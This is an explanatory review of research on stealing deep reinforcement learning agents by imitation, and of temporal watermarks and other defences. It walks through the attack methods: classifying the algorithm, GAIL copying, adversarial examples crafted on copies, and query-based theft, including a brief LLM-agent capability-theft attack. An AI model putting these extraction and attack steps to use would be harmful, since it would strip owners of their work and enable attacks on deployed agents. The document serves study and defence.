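# Stealing and watermarking deep reinforcement learning models: the work of Kangjie Chen, Tianwei Zhang and colleagues

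## What can be stolen from a reinforcement learning agent, and who first studied it?

Deep reinforcement learning (DRL) trains a neural network to make decisions by trial and error. The network controls an agent, such as a game player or a robot, and training strengthens behaviour that earns more reward. *SoK* (2026), a review of DRL in cybersecurity, names game playing, robotics and chip design as fields where the method has excelled. A competitor can steal a finished agent. In 2021 Kangjie Chen, Shangwei Guo, Tianwei Zhang and colleagues published two papers on such theft. In one they rebuild an agent by watching it act. In the other they hide a mark in an agent's behaviour so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. Together, the papers raise the question of whether an agent rebuilt by watching a marked one would also carry the mark.

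### What a policy is

An attacker can steal the agent's policy, the rule that turns each situation into an action. For example, in Cart-Pole, a small simulated task that appears in both 2021 papers, the agent has to keep a pole from falling over on a moving cart. At every step the agent receives the state, which consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the velocity of the pole's tip. It then pushes the cart left or right, and earns a reward of +1 for every step it lasts. A run of the task, called an episode, ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or time runs out. The time limit is 500 steps in the 2019 experiments described below and 200 in the 2021 ones.

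Behzadan and Munir (2018), in *The Faults in Our π\*s*, an early survey of security in DRL, give the standard definitions of deterministic and stochastic policies. A deterministic policy maps each state to one action, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and the agent draws from those probabilities. If the pole leans slightly to the right, a deterministic policy might push right every time, while a stochastic one might push right in 80% of cases and left in the rest. The list of probabilities for one state is the action probability distribution (APD). An observer can learn a deterministic policy's action in a given state from a single observation, but needs many visits to the same state to estimate an APD.

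The goal of training is a policy that maximizes the expected value of the return, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$, where $r_{t+k}$ is the reward at step $t+k$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The 2021 attack covers five families of algorithms for training such a policy.

One of them, the Deep Q-Network (DQN), is value-based. Its network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the return that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training pushes these estimates towards agreement with each other:

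$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. The trained agent takes whichever action has the highest estimated value, so its policy is deterministic.

The other four are actor-critic methods, in which the model has two parts. The actor outputs the APD, and the critic estimates the expected return. Training makes an action more probable when it turns out better than the critic's estimate. Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C) is the basic version. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. ACKTR also limits its updates, using an approximation called a Kronecker-factored trust region, and ACER reuses stored experience from earlier episodes.

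### Copying the file and copying the behaviour

Policies for real machines are worth stealing because they are expensive to produce, unlike a Cart-Pole policy, which a laptop can train in minutes. In *Temporal Watermarks for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) attribute their value to the computation and expertise that go into them. *Stealthy Imitation* (2024), a later paper on policy theft, adds the cost of faithful simulators and real-world validation. A thief avoids most of these costs. In *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*, Chen, Guo and colleagues point to the driving companies Wayve and Mobileye as signs that a market for such policies exists.

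An attacker may also copy an agent to attack the original rather than to resell the copy. The attacker can search the replica for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network choose wrongly, and these often work on the original too. In 2018, Behzadan and Munir had already warned of both the loss of intellectual property and the use of replicas in further attacks.

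The theft can happen in two ways. The first is to copy the parameter file. A DRL policy often consists only of a neural network's weights and biases, so someone with physical access to the device may be able to take all of it. The copy then matches the original in every state, including states that no normal episode reaches.

The second way, called model extraction here, is to rebuild the policy from its behaviour without copying the file. The attacker has only black-box access, meaning they can run the agent and see its actions but not its parameters or internal probabilities. For example, a thief might buy a robot, record what it does in various situations, and train a new network on the recordings. Training a policy to reproduce the behaviour of another agent or a person is called imitation learning, which researchers first developed for learning from human demonstrations. The copy may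 not match the original in situations the thief never recorded.

An owner can look for a watermark or a fingerprint in a suspected copy. A watermark is a behaviour that the owner trains into the model. A fingerprint is a trait the model has without any change to its training, such as the exact place where a classifier switches from one answer to another. Watermarks for ordinary neural networks came before those for agents. In 2017, Yusuke Uchida and colleagues wrote a string of bits into a network's parameters, but an owner can read such a mark only with access to the suspect's parameters. Other schemes train the network to give preset answers to a few special inputs, so the owner can check a suspect without that access. This is harder with an agent, because one odd action changes the states that follow and may lead to a crash.

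### The two papers of 2019

In June 2019, Vahid Behzadan and William Hsu of Kansas State University studied both the theft of deep reinforcement learning (DRL) policies and defenses against it. *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) defines model extraction for DRL as replicating a policy from observations of its actions in response to states. They note that the problem "closely resembles that of imitation learning" and conclude that an attacker can use existing imitation techniques unchanged.

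The technique they took was Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which Todd Hester and colleagues had designed to give agents a head start from expert recordings. DQfD first trains a Q-network on the recordings alone. Its loss adds several terms together, and the one that does the imitating is

$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\,[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the action the expert took, and $l$ is a margin that is zero for that action and positive for every other. The loss is zero only when the network's estimate for the expert's action exceeds its estimate for every other action by at least the margin. The remaining terms push the estimates to satisfy the reward equation given earlier, over one step and over ten, and keep the weights small. After this stage, the imitator starts to act in the environment and also learns from its own experience.

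Behzadan and Hsu produced nine imitators from recordings of 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 observations of Cart-Pole agents trained with DQN, A2C and PPO2 (an implementation of PPO). They assume that the attacker has a replica of the environment and sees the agent's response to each state and every reward. Such an attacker could train a good Cart-Pole agent without stealing anything, but the recordings let it train one that resembles a particular target.

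They only needed the copy to resemble the original because they wanted to use it to attack the original. In the first experiment, they used the imitator's Q-values to train an adversary that decides when to disturb the target's view of the state so that the target takes the worst action. About 6 to 11 disturbances per episode were enough to reduce the targets' scores by between 478 and 491 of the 500 available points. In the second, they crafted adversarial examples on the imitators and tried them on the originals. With 5,000 recorded observations, 156 to 175 examples per 500-step episode changed the original's action. With 1,000 observations, the number fell to 75 for PPO2, 22 for A2C and 3 for DQN.

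This is weak evidence that an agent can be stolen for its own sake. The authors say that the 100,000 training steps they show were too few for the imitators to converge on an optimal policy. They plot the imitators' learning curves but don't report how often the copy and the original choose the same action. Still, the experiment is recognisably model extraction against DRL, carried out by imitation.

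In their other paper, *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) consider theft from the owner's side. They distinguish "indirect replication of policies through imitation learning", which they mention as already shown to be feasible, from direct copying of the weights, which their watermark is designed to address.

The watermark is a secret second game. The owner builds a verification environment whose states never occur in the real task, though they have the same format, so that one network can play both. In each secret state exactly one action leads onward and earns a positive reward. Any other action earns a penalty and ends the episode. For Cart-Pole the authors chose four states with the cart 5 units from the centre and the pole at 25 degrees, just outside the ranges that the simulator allows (4.8 units and 24 degrees), with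 both velocities at zero. The states form a loop:

| Secret state | Cart position | Pole angle | Required action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | −25° | push right | 2 |
| 2 | −5 | +25° | push left | 3 |
| 3 | +5 | −25° | push right | 4 |
| 4 | +5 | +25° | push left | 1 |

During training, the DQN agent plays one episode of the secret game after every ten episodes of Cart-Pole. To test a suspected copy, the owner runs it in the secret game and checks whether it follows the loop. If a thief has retrained the copy so that it no longer follows the loop perfectly, the owner can still use its average score in the secret game to judge how strongly to suspect it.

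In Behzadan and Hsu's test, the watermarked agent scored the maximum of 500 in both Cart-Pole and the secret game. Unmarked DQN, A2C and PPO2 agents also scored 500 in Cart-Pole, but only 1.4, 2.81 and 2.43 in the secret game. The gap is large, but the test included only three unmarked agents, and the loop is short. A deterministic policy needs only four correct actions to repeat the loop indefinitely. If its actions in these unfamiliar states were coin flips, one unmarked policy in sixteen would pass. A longer loop would make this less likely, but Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge that more complex sequences take more training.

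In their 2021 watermark paper, Chen and colleagues argue against this scheme because a suitable extra environment is often hard to find, and a thief who notices the impossible states can falsify the answers. They add that the scheme was tested only on DQN in 2019, and that the test did not check whether the watermark survives changes to the stolen model. Their own watermark uses states from the task itself.

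### Who was first?

Chen is the first author of both 2021 papers, Guo is the second and corresponding author, Zhang is third, and Yang Liu is last. Shuxin Li also co-wrote the watermark paper, and Xiaofei Xie co-wrote the attack paper. Most of them worked at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The watermark paper appeared at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, on 3–7 May 2021, and the attack paper at AsiaCCS, a computer security conference, on 7–11 June.

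The attack is the older project, though. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) released a first version under the same title in June 2020, without Guo as an author. They claimed the first method for extracting black-box DRL models "only from their actions with the environment". They made a broader claim in the abstract of the 2021 AsiaCCS paper, calling their work "the first model extraction attack against Deep Reinforcement Learning", and wrote in the introduction that nobody had yet explored whether such extraction was possible.

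That claim is wrong as stated. Behzadan and Hsu had posed the same problem two years earlier and approached it with the same general idea that Chen and colleagues present as their key insight. The 2020 version cites neither of the 2019 papers. The AsiaCCS version cites the watermark paper but not the imitation paper, which is odd, because the watermark paper's introduction refers to the imitation work.

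There is an earlier candidate even for the narrower claim of 2020. In May 2019, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (Yiran Chen of Duke University, who was not involved in this project) published *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which describes an attacker who cannot interact with the environment and only eavesdrops on the agent. In one variant, the attacker sees states and actions but no rewards, and trains an "imitator" network to predict the agent's next action. The targets were DQN and PPO agents in Atari games. Inkawhich and colleagues also wanted to create adversarial examples, and did not treat the imitator as a stolen model.

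Chen and colleagues can fairly claim the first attack in this line of work that aims to produce a copy of the agent and measures how good the copy is. They judge the copy on accuracy (it earns as much reward as the original) and fidelity (it chooses the same actions), and they define a successful extraction by bounds on both. They also add a classifier, which neither 2019 team had, that guesses the target's algorithm family from its actions so that the attacker can train the copy with a matching method. They also use the attack against agents that carry the 2019 watermark.

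In their stated threat model, the attacker also has less information than the one in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, seeing only states and actions. But the procedure repeats the imitation until the copy's reward reaches the target's, so in practice the attacker must also be able to measure both agents' rewards.

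## How does the attack copy an agent from its actions, and how well does it work?

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with black-box access, who can run the target agent in its normal environment but can't set the states directly and doesn't know the network's structure or training algorithm. The attacker first guesses which algorithm family produced the target, then trains a copy with a matching algorithm.

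### What counts as a copy

Chen and colleagues call an attack a $(\delta, \xi)$ extraction if the copy meets two bounds on every sequence of states $s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\left|E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i^*)\right] - E\left[\sum_{i=1}^{T} r(s_i, a_i)\right]\right| \le \delta$$

$$E\left[d(\{a_1^*, \dots, a_T^*\}, \{a_1, \dots, a_T\})\right] \le \xi$$

Here $a_i^*$ is the target's action in state $s_i$, $a_i$ is the copy's, and $d$ is the distance between the two agents' action distributions. The first bound is accuracy and the second is fidelity. Neither is enough alone. For example, two Cart-Pole agents can both earn the maximum reward while pushing the cart quite differently.

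The paper's theorem states that anyone can carry out such an extraction with an imitation learning algorithm that keeps the copy's action distributions within some distance $\epsilon$ of the target's on every sequence of states. The theorem also requires that the imitator and the target draw on the same class of policies, and that the reward at stake on the steps where they disagree is less than $\delta$. Finally, the proof needs $\epsilon \le \xi$. The paper prints this condition backwards, as $\xi \le \epsilon$, but the error doesn't affect its experiments, which set the two equal.

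The theorem's claim about fidelity is true almost by definition, but the proof of its claim about reward has a gap. The proof adds up the reward on the steps where the two agents act differently, which is valid only if both agents go through the same states. In a real task, one different action changes every state that follows. If the copy makes a wrong move at step 20 of a 200-step Cart-Pole episode and the pole falls, it loses 180 points, but the bound counts only one.

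Small error rates can therefore greatly reduce reward. Suppose a copy errs once in a thousand steps and every error ends the episode. The loss is 0.2 points per episode by the theorem's accounting, but the expected loss is about 19. Many Cart-Pole errors are recoverable, so a real copy would do better. The standard reference for such compounding errors is Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The theorem doesn't rule out compounding errors, so experiments are needed to show whether the attack preserves reward.

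Chen and colleagues also take the "same class of policies" condition to mean that the attacker must use the target's training algorithm. But a class of policies is normally the set of policies a network can represent, and PPO and A2C can train identical networks, so the condition doesn't require the same algorithm. The case for guessing the algorithm family must therefore also depend on experiments.

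### Guessing the algorithm family

The attacker guesses the family with a classifier trained on the actions of shadow models, which are agents of known families that the attacker trains in the same environment. Chen and colleagues did this in Cart-Pole and in the Atari game Pong. For each game, they kept 50 shadow models from each of the five families, all with rewards above a set threshold, and recorded 50 action sequences from each model, for a total of 12,500. Each sequence was up to 200 actions long, enough to cover a whole Cart-Pole episode but only a small part of a Pong game, which can last up to 10,000 actions.

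The classifier is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and can retain information from early items until the end. It takes only the actions, not the states, and outputs a probability for each family. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Target's family | Cart-Pole | Pong | Cart-Pole, target with an extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 82% | 68% | 72% |
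| PPO | 99% | 86% | 65% |
| ACER | 54% | 99% | 59% |
| ACKTR | 82% | 93% | 66% |
| DQN | 95% | 100% | 96% |
| Average | 82.4% | about 89% | 71.6% |

In Cart-Pole, the classifier misclassified ACER models as A2C in 28% of cases and as ACKTR in 19%. A feed-forward network averaged only 60% accuracy in the same game and a random forest 44.6%, which suggests that much of the information is in the order of the actions. An attacker can record several episodes and use the most frequent prediction, but this won't help if the target consistently resembles the wrong family.

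The first two columns of the table come from a flawed test. The authors randomly split the sequences, not the models, 8:2 into training and test sets. Almost every shadow model would then have sequences in both sets, so the classifier could score well by recognising individual models.

A second test mostly removes this worry. The authors trained new Cart-Pole targets with altered settings, so the classifier could not have learned to recognize these particular models. Average accuracy was 79% with a 50% higher learning rate, 78.4% with a 20% lower one, and 80% with twice as many training steps. Recognizing individual models can therefore explain only a few points of the original 82.4%. Accuracy fell further, to 71.6%, when the authors added a layer to the targets' networks.

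The second test did not cover Pong. The researchers trained their models with OpenAI Baselines, a public code library, and an owner's private implementation of PPO might behave differently. They acknowledge that the classifier will misidentify any target outside its five families, such as a combination of several models.

### Training the copy

For the second stage, the attacker uses generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). It trains two networks against each other. The generator is the copy itself, a policy that acts in the environment. The discriminator takes a state and an action and estimates $D(s,a)$, the probability that the pair came from the copy and not from the target. The contest is

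$$\min_G \max_D \; E_G[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi^*}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

where $E_G$ averages over the copy's pairs and $E_{\pi^*}$ over the target's. In each round:

1. The copy plays in the environment, which produces a fresh set of state-action pairs.
2. An update to the discriminator moves $D$ towards 1 on the copy's pairs and towards 0 on the target's.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO updates the copy, with $-\log D(s,a)$ in place of the game's reward. The copy earns more for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the target.

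This is Ho and Ermon's convention. Chen and colleagues describe $D$ as the probability that the target produced the pair, but the loss in their paper trains $D$ to output the probability that the target did not produce it.

GAIL trains the copy on the states that its own actions lead to, so the copy earns less reward when it drifts away from the target's usual states. This partly reduces the compounding errors that come from simply fitting a network to the recorded actions, but only for an attacker who has access to the environment.

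GAIL doesn't always succeed, so Chen and colleagues stop each run after 100 iterations, compare the copy's reward with the target's, and start again if it falls short. In one PPO example, the first run failed and the second matched the target. The "100%" accuracy they report means that an attacker who keeps trying can get a copy that matches the target's reward, not that every run succeeds.

Chen and colleagues ran the copying process 30 times for PPO and DQN targets in Cart-Pole. Copies often reached high rewards when trained with the target's own algorithm family, but rarely when trained with another. In one example, a PPO copy of an ACER target never matched the target's performance. These results are the main evidence that the classifier is useful. They are odd, because people also use imitation learning to copy humans, who have no algorithm family. Using the same family may matter for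 this implementation on this task but not in general.

The 97% fidelity figure is the share of states in which the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the PPO copy's actions and the target's was below 0.05, not the share of actions on which the two agents agreed. This measure is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Chen and colleagues computed it by giving both agents the same states and sampling 100 actions from each agent in each state.

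That threshold is fairly loose. By the formula in the paper, with natural logarithms, a copy that pushes left 70% of the time would still pass if the target does so 50% of the time. As a control, Chen and colleagues also tested a shadow model from the same family, trained from scratch, and its divergence from the target was often much larger than the copy's. This is convincing evidence that the imitation transferred something of the particular target's behaviour. For DQN, whose policy is deterministic, the copy also chose the same action as the target in nearly all states.

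All of these imitation results come from Cart-Pole, although the paper's abstract reports high fidelity and accuracy without limiting the claim to one game, and the introduction refers to "various tasks and algorithms".

### The Pong attack

Chen and colleagues did use copies in Pong, to attack the original agent with adversarial examples. Behzadan and Hsu had already tried this in Cart-Pole. The 2021 team used the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every part of the input by a fixed amount in the direction that most increases the network's loss:

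$$s_{adv} = s + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_s L(s,a))$$

Here $\epsilon$, the size of the disturbance, is 0.15. Chen and colleagues needed the copy because the gradient depends on parameters that the target's owner keeps hidden. They made 1,000 examples on each model, tried them on the targets, and averaged the success rates over three repeats.

| Target's family | Examples from a model of the same family | Best result from another family |
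|---|---|---|
| A2C | 62% | 30% (ACER) |
| PPO | 16% | 15% (ACER) |
| ACER | 62% | 17% (A2C) |
| ACKTR | 42% | 30% (A2C) |
| DQN | 24% | 16% (A2C) |

The same family always did best, though the difference was negligible for PPO. But the authors compared the copies only with shadow models of other families, not with ordinary shadow models of the same family, so the gain could come entirely from knowing the family rather than from imitation. They also don't report the reward or fidelity of the Pong copies, so the experiment doesn't show that the attack can steal a good Pong player.

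*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) has since applied the idea to robots. Its attacker trains a substitute policy on recordings of safe behaviour, then uses it to craft disturbances, without querying the target in either step.

### What does the thief gain?

Before the second stage, the attacker has already trained 50 competent agents of each family in the target's own environment, so an attacker who only wants a good Cart-Pole agent could stop there. Chen and colleagues say the second stage takes about as many resources as training a new model from scratch, although starting from one of the shadow models could reduce this.

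The second stage is useful for attacking the original agent. It would also be useful if the target were better than anything the attacker could train without copying it, which is when theft would do the most commercial harm. The experiments don't test this case, because Cart-Pole is easy to master.

Some evidence suggests that the method works less well on harder tasks. In *FLARE*, which uses Pong and Ms. Pac-Man in its own experiments, Tekgul and Asokan (2023) report that they tried to implement the attack and could not obtain good stolen policies. They suggest that the original experiments used simpler tasks. They give no scores or details of the attempt, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is, and their implementation may have been faulty. But the failure is consistent with the original paper reporting no reward for its Pong copies.

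*Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (2025) argues more generally that imitation is a poor way to copy the most valuable policies, such as those for self-driving cars, because they depend on huge amounts of varied and private data. A thief with one robot, or with paid and rate-limited access to a policy, may not be able to collect enough recordings, and an imperfect copy is worth less. This argument helps defend the paper's own watermark, which such copying might remove, but it seems right for an attacker who can only watch.

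### Stealing without the environment

*Stealthy Imitation*, by Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz (ICML 2024), copies a policy without access to its environment or a simulator. The attacker doesn't even know what the policy's inputs mean or what range they fall in, but can send it any input and read the output, for instance over a network. Chen and colleagues' attacker can't do that, so neither attack is simply stronger than the other.

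The difficulty is to find inputs that resemble the target's real states. The authors' idea is that a policy behaves more simply far outside the states it trained on, and so is easier to imitate there. Inputs on which imitation is hard are probably realistic ones. The attacker starts with a guess at the distribution of states, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each input, and repeats four steps:

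1. Draw states from the current guess and record the target's actions.
2. Train a copy on these pairs by ordinary supervised learning.
3. Train a discriminator, much like GAIL's, to tell the copy's actions from the target's.
4. Recompute the mean and spread of the guess, giving more weight to states where the discriminator tells the two apart easily.

Finally, the attacker picks the guess that was hardest to imitate and trains a final copy on it. To test this selection rule, the researchers made 600 artificial guesses for each of three simulated walking and running tasks. The closer a guess was to the real states, the harder the target was to imitate, with rank correlations between distance and difficulty of −0.78 to −0.84.

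The copies did well on two of the three tasks. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the copy earned 97% of the target's return after 5 million queries, against 70% for the best simpler method. After 50 million queries, the figures were 98% in Hopper, 101% in Walker2D and 47% in HalfCheetah. The attack was also tested on policies that other people had published online for a simulated robot arm. With 10 million queries, the copies achieved about 100% of the target's return at reaching, 70% at picking up and placing an object, and 21% at sliding one. In the arm tests, the attack's starting guess was a fixed distance from the true mean and had the true spread, which a real attacker wouldn't know.

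These attackers copied their targets using supervised learning, without ever identifying the training algorithm. The targets came from two algorithm families outside Chen and colleagues' five. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to match the family in general, at least when the attacker can choose the queries and the actions are continuous numbers, which reveal more than a choice between left and right.

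More recent work often concerns agents built on large language models. *From Service Access to Capability Theft* (2026) describes CapaTheft, an attack in which a weaker agent first tries a task alone. If it fails, the attacker queries the stronger agent until it succeeds or the query budget runs out. Another model turns the record of the successful run into a written workflow for the weaker agent and refines it without further queries. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) treats cloning as a current threat to routing policies, which decide which agent in a group handles each task. The field is still small for conventional agents, and in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues call research on the security of reinforcement learning "comparatively limited". The successful thefts in Cart-Pole and on the simulated robots were all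 research experiments, not thefts of deployed products.

### Can an owner prevent it?

Chen and colleagues propose three defences but leave them all to future work. The first is to detect the thief by an unusual pattern of queries. But they also note that their attacker runs the agent only in normal states, which makes query analysis hard. Nobody seems to have tested the idea directly against imitation.

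The second is to make the agent's behaviour more random, which somewhat lowers its performance. In Piazza and Behzadan's (2021) *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, the agent takes its best action with probability $\delta$ (unrelated to the $\delta$ above). Otherwise it picks at random among the actions whose estimated value is within $\rho$ of the best, if there are any. The expected loss per decision is then at most $(1-\delta)\rho$. In Cart-Pole, Breakout and Space Invaders, imitators that learned from the randomised agent generally scored below a control early in training, so the defence delayed imitation but did not prevent it. Piazza and Behzadan tested only the imitation method that Behzadan and Hsu had used, not GAIL or the family classifier.

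Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, had already used randomness more cleverly. The owner trains several policies together and picks one at random for each episode. Each policy completes the task, but an observer who doesn't know which one is running learns their average, which the policies are trained to make perform badly. For instance, if one policy goes left around an obstacle and another goes right, a copy that picks a side again at every step may move back and forth in front of it.

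In a 10×10 grid where each step loses one point, the best possible policy averaged −9 and a pair of such policies averaged −15.27. A copy trained on a million steps of the pair's play averaged −45.18. The protection is strong, but the owner's agent takes about six more steps to reach the goal. Zhan and colleagues considered only copying by supervised learning. They set GAIL aside because it requires the thief to run unfinished copies in the environment, which may take substantial resources, but Chen and colleagues' attacker does this.

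*Stealthy Imitation* includes a defence against its own attack, in which the policy responds with a random action to any input outside the range seen in training. This cut the copies' returns to 0%, 7% and 4% of the target's in the three walking and running tasks. The defence wouldn't affect an attacker who sends only normal states. It could also be dangerous on a real robot, which would act at random in an unfamiliar but genuine situation.

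Chen and colleagues' third proposal is to train the agent with a new algorithm and keep the algorithm secret, so that the attacker can't match it. Nobody appears to have tested this directly either, but Stealthy Imitation works without any knowledge of the algorithm, which suggests that secrecy would do little to stop an attacker who can query the policy freely.

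## How does the temporal watermark identify a stolen agent, and how reliable is it?

The temporal watermark by Chen and colleagues is meant to help an owner prove that someone has stolen an agent by copying its parameter file, even though the thief may have retrained or compressed the copy a little. Before releasing the agent, the owner trains it to act unusually in a short sequence of ordinary states. Later the owner puts a suspect agent in those states and checks whether it acts the same way. The owner needs only black-box access to the suspect. Chen's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Backdoor in deep learning*, presents the scheme as a protective use of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that particular inputs trigger.

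Chen and colleagues want the watermark to meet four requirements:

1. **Functionality-preserving:** the marked agent does its task about as well as the clean one.
2. **State-preserving:** the test states belong to the task itself, unlike those of Behzadan and Hsu.
3. **Damage-free:** the agent also performs about as well in the marked states themselves.
4. **Robust:** the mark survives common changes to the stolen model.

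They express the first requirement as a probability that should be close to 1:

$$\Pr\left[\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^j r(s_j,\hat{M}(s_j)) \ge \sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^j r(s_j,M(s_j)) - \delta\right]$$

Here $M$ is the clean model, $\hat{M}$ is the marked one, and $\delta$ is a small permitted loss of reward. The third requirement uses the same formula but sums rewards only over the marked states. The experiments don't report either probability, only average scores on the whole task.

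### Finding states where the action hardly matters

One odd action can make an agent fail its task, so the owner needs states in which the agent can take any action and still do well, which Chen and colleagues call damage-free states. Let $a^*$ be the agent's most probable action in a state. The state is $(\epsilon, \psi)$ damage-free if the variance of the APD is below $\epsilon$ and the agent still scores at least $\psi$ in the episode after taking any action other than $a^*$.

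A high variance means the agent strongly prefers one action, which suggests the choice is important. In Cart-Pole, the variance limit was 0.15 and the minimum score was 195 out of 200. (The paper swaps the two symbols when it gives these numbers.) If the agent pushes left with probability $p$, the variance is $(p-0.5)^2$, so the limit excludes only states where the agent gives one action a probability above about 89%. The minimum score is probably the stricter test.

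The first of the scheme's three algorithms, WMGen, searches for sequences of damage-free states:

1. Start the environment in a random normal state.
2. Record the clean agent's APD and its preferred action.
3. Try each of the other actions, play each resulting episode to the end, and note the lowest score.
4. If the state passes both tests, add it to the sequence, draw an action from the APD, and repeat from step 2 in the next state.
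5. If it fails, throw away the sequence and start again.

WMGen stops when it has the required number of sequences, each of a set length. In Cart-Pole the final watermark was six states long.

The search tests one unusual action at a time, but the watermark may need several in a row. In Cart-Pole, Chen and colleagues could never obtain a full sequence if the agent took the opposite action in every state, so they changed the action only in every second state. The algorithm also doesn't say how many episodes to play for each alternative action, so if the agent acts randomly, one good score could be luck.

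This brute-force search takes many episodes when there are many actions. If each state independently has a 50% chance of being damage-free, WMGen would have to test 126 states on average to find six in a row. That takes 126 extra episodes with two actions, but 2,142 with 18, as in some Atari games. If the actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, there are infinitely many alternatives, so the owner can only test a sample. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* avoids the search by hiding its mark in the random noise that a continuous policy adds to its actions, but the method doesn't cover deterministic policies.

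### Training the mark into the agent

The second algorithm, Mark, pays the agent to change its habits in the states that WMGen found. For each one, the owner picks a random action $\hat{a}$ other than the preferred action and adds a bonus $\eta$ to its reward:

$$r_e(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \eta & \text{if } s \text{ is a chosen state and } a = \hat{a} \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

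In Cart-Pole, the bonus was 10, compared with an ordinary reward of 1 per step. The owner then trains the agent as usual with the new reward.

Chen and colleagues used two training methods. Their Cart-Pole agent learned with REINFORCE, an older method that makes an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. Its loss in each state is

$$L(s) = -\log \pi(a \mid s)\, G(s), \qquad G(s) = r_e(s,a) + \gamma G(s')$$

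where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of the action and $s'$ is the next state. The bonus increases $G$, so training makes $\hat{a}$ more probable. For DQN, $r_e$ replaces $r$ in the equation for $Q(s,a)$ given earlier, so the bonus raises the estimated value of $\hat{a}$.

The agent must encounter the chosen states often enough to learn the watermark without forgetting the task. In Cart-Pole, every tenth training episode started from a seed that led to those states. With DQN, the researchers sampled stored experiences with large errors more often than others.

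Training stops when the agent's reward on a validation set reaches a threshold. The owner then runs the agent from the first state of each sequence. The agent always takes its most probable action, and the owner records the states it visits and its new APDs as the watermark.

Mark has two gaps. It doesn't check that the new APDs differ much from the old ones, but an owner can't recognise a copy by behaviour that the clean agent already had. Also, because the marked agent acts differently, it may visit states that WMGen never tested, and Mark doesn't check whether those are damage-free.

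### Testing a suspect

The third algorithm, Verify, compares the suspect's APDs with the recorded ones. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues put the suspect in the first marked state and collected 10,000 actions to estimate its APD. If the suspect couldn't reach the next marked state, they stopped and counted it as clean. Otherwise they repeated the process until the end of the sequence.

The distance between two APDs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ. If the marked agent takes action $a$ with probability $p_a$ and the suspect does so with probability $p'_a$, the divergence is

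$$d_s = \sum_a p_a \log \frac{p_a}{p'_a}$$

Verify adds up the divergences over each sequence and averages the totals over all sequences. It identifies the suspect as a copy if this average is at most $\tau$, which was 0.5 in the experiments.

For example, suppose the marked agent pushes left with probability 0.3 and right with probability 0.7. If the suspect's probabilities are 0.35 and 0.65, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is

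$$0.3 \ln\frac{0.3}{0.35} + 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.65} \approx 0.006$$

If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 1.03, so this state alone puts the suspect over the threshold.

The threshold can be too loose, though. If the marked agent had this same APD in all six states, a suspect that pushed left or right by coin flip would have a divergence of 0.082 in each. The total would be 0.494, and Verify would classify the suspect as a copy. The marked agent therefore needs stronger preferences than these in at least some states, but Mark doesn't guarantee that.

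Chen and colleagues suggest that detection was less accurate in Cart-Pole than in their other task because the owner can only estimate a random agent's APD from samples. But with 10,000 samples, that error adds only about 0.00005 to the divergence in a two-action state, by a standard approximation. A more likely cause is the rule about reaching the next state, or the network's use of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons. If the researchers left dropout on while recording the watermark, the recorded APDs would be partly random.

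### Deterministic policies

Chen and colleagues say their method also works for deterministic policies, such as those DQN produces. They treat the APD of such a policy as 1 for the chosen action and 0 for all others. This breaks two parts of the method, and they don't explain in the paper how they dealt with either.

The first is the variance test. With $k$ actions, the variance of a deterministic agent's action probabilities is $(k-1)/k^2$ in every state, however important the choice is. In LunarLander, a simulated task in which the agent lands a spacecraft using four actions, the variance is always 0.1875, which is above the Cart-Pole limit of 0.15. The paper advises a lower limit for tasks with more actions, so an owner who followed WMGen literally would find no damage-free states in LunarLander. The owner could skip the variance test and rely on the minimum score, or look for states where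 the network gives several actions similar Q-values.

The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the suspect chooses the recorded action and infinite if it doesn't. One different action anywhere therefore clears the suspect, whatever the threshold. Programmers often avoid infinities by replacing zero probabilities with a small number, but this helps little here. With a minimum of 1 in 10,000, one mismatch still adds about 9.2, so the owner would need at least 19 sequences to keep the average below 0.5. Chen and colleagues don't say how many they used.

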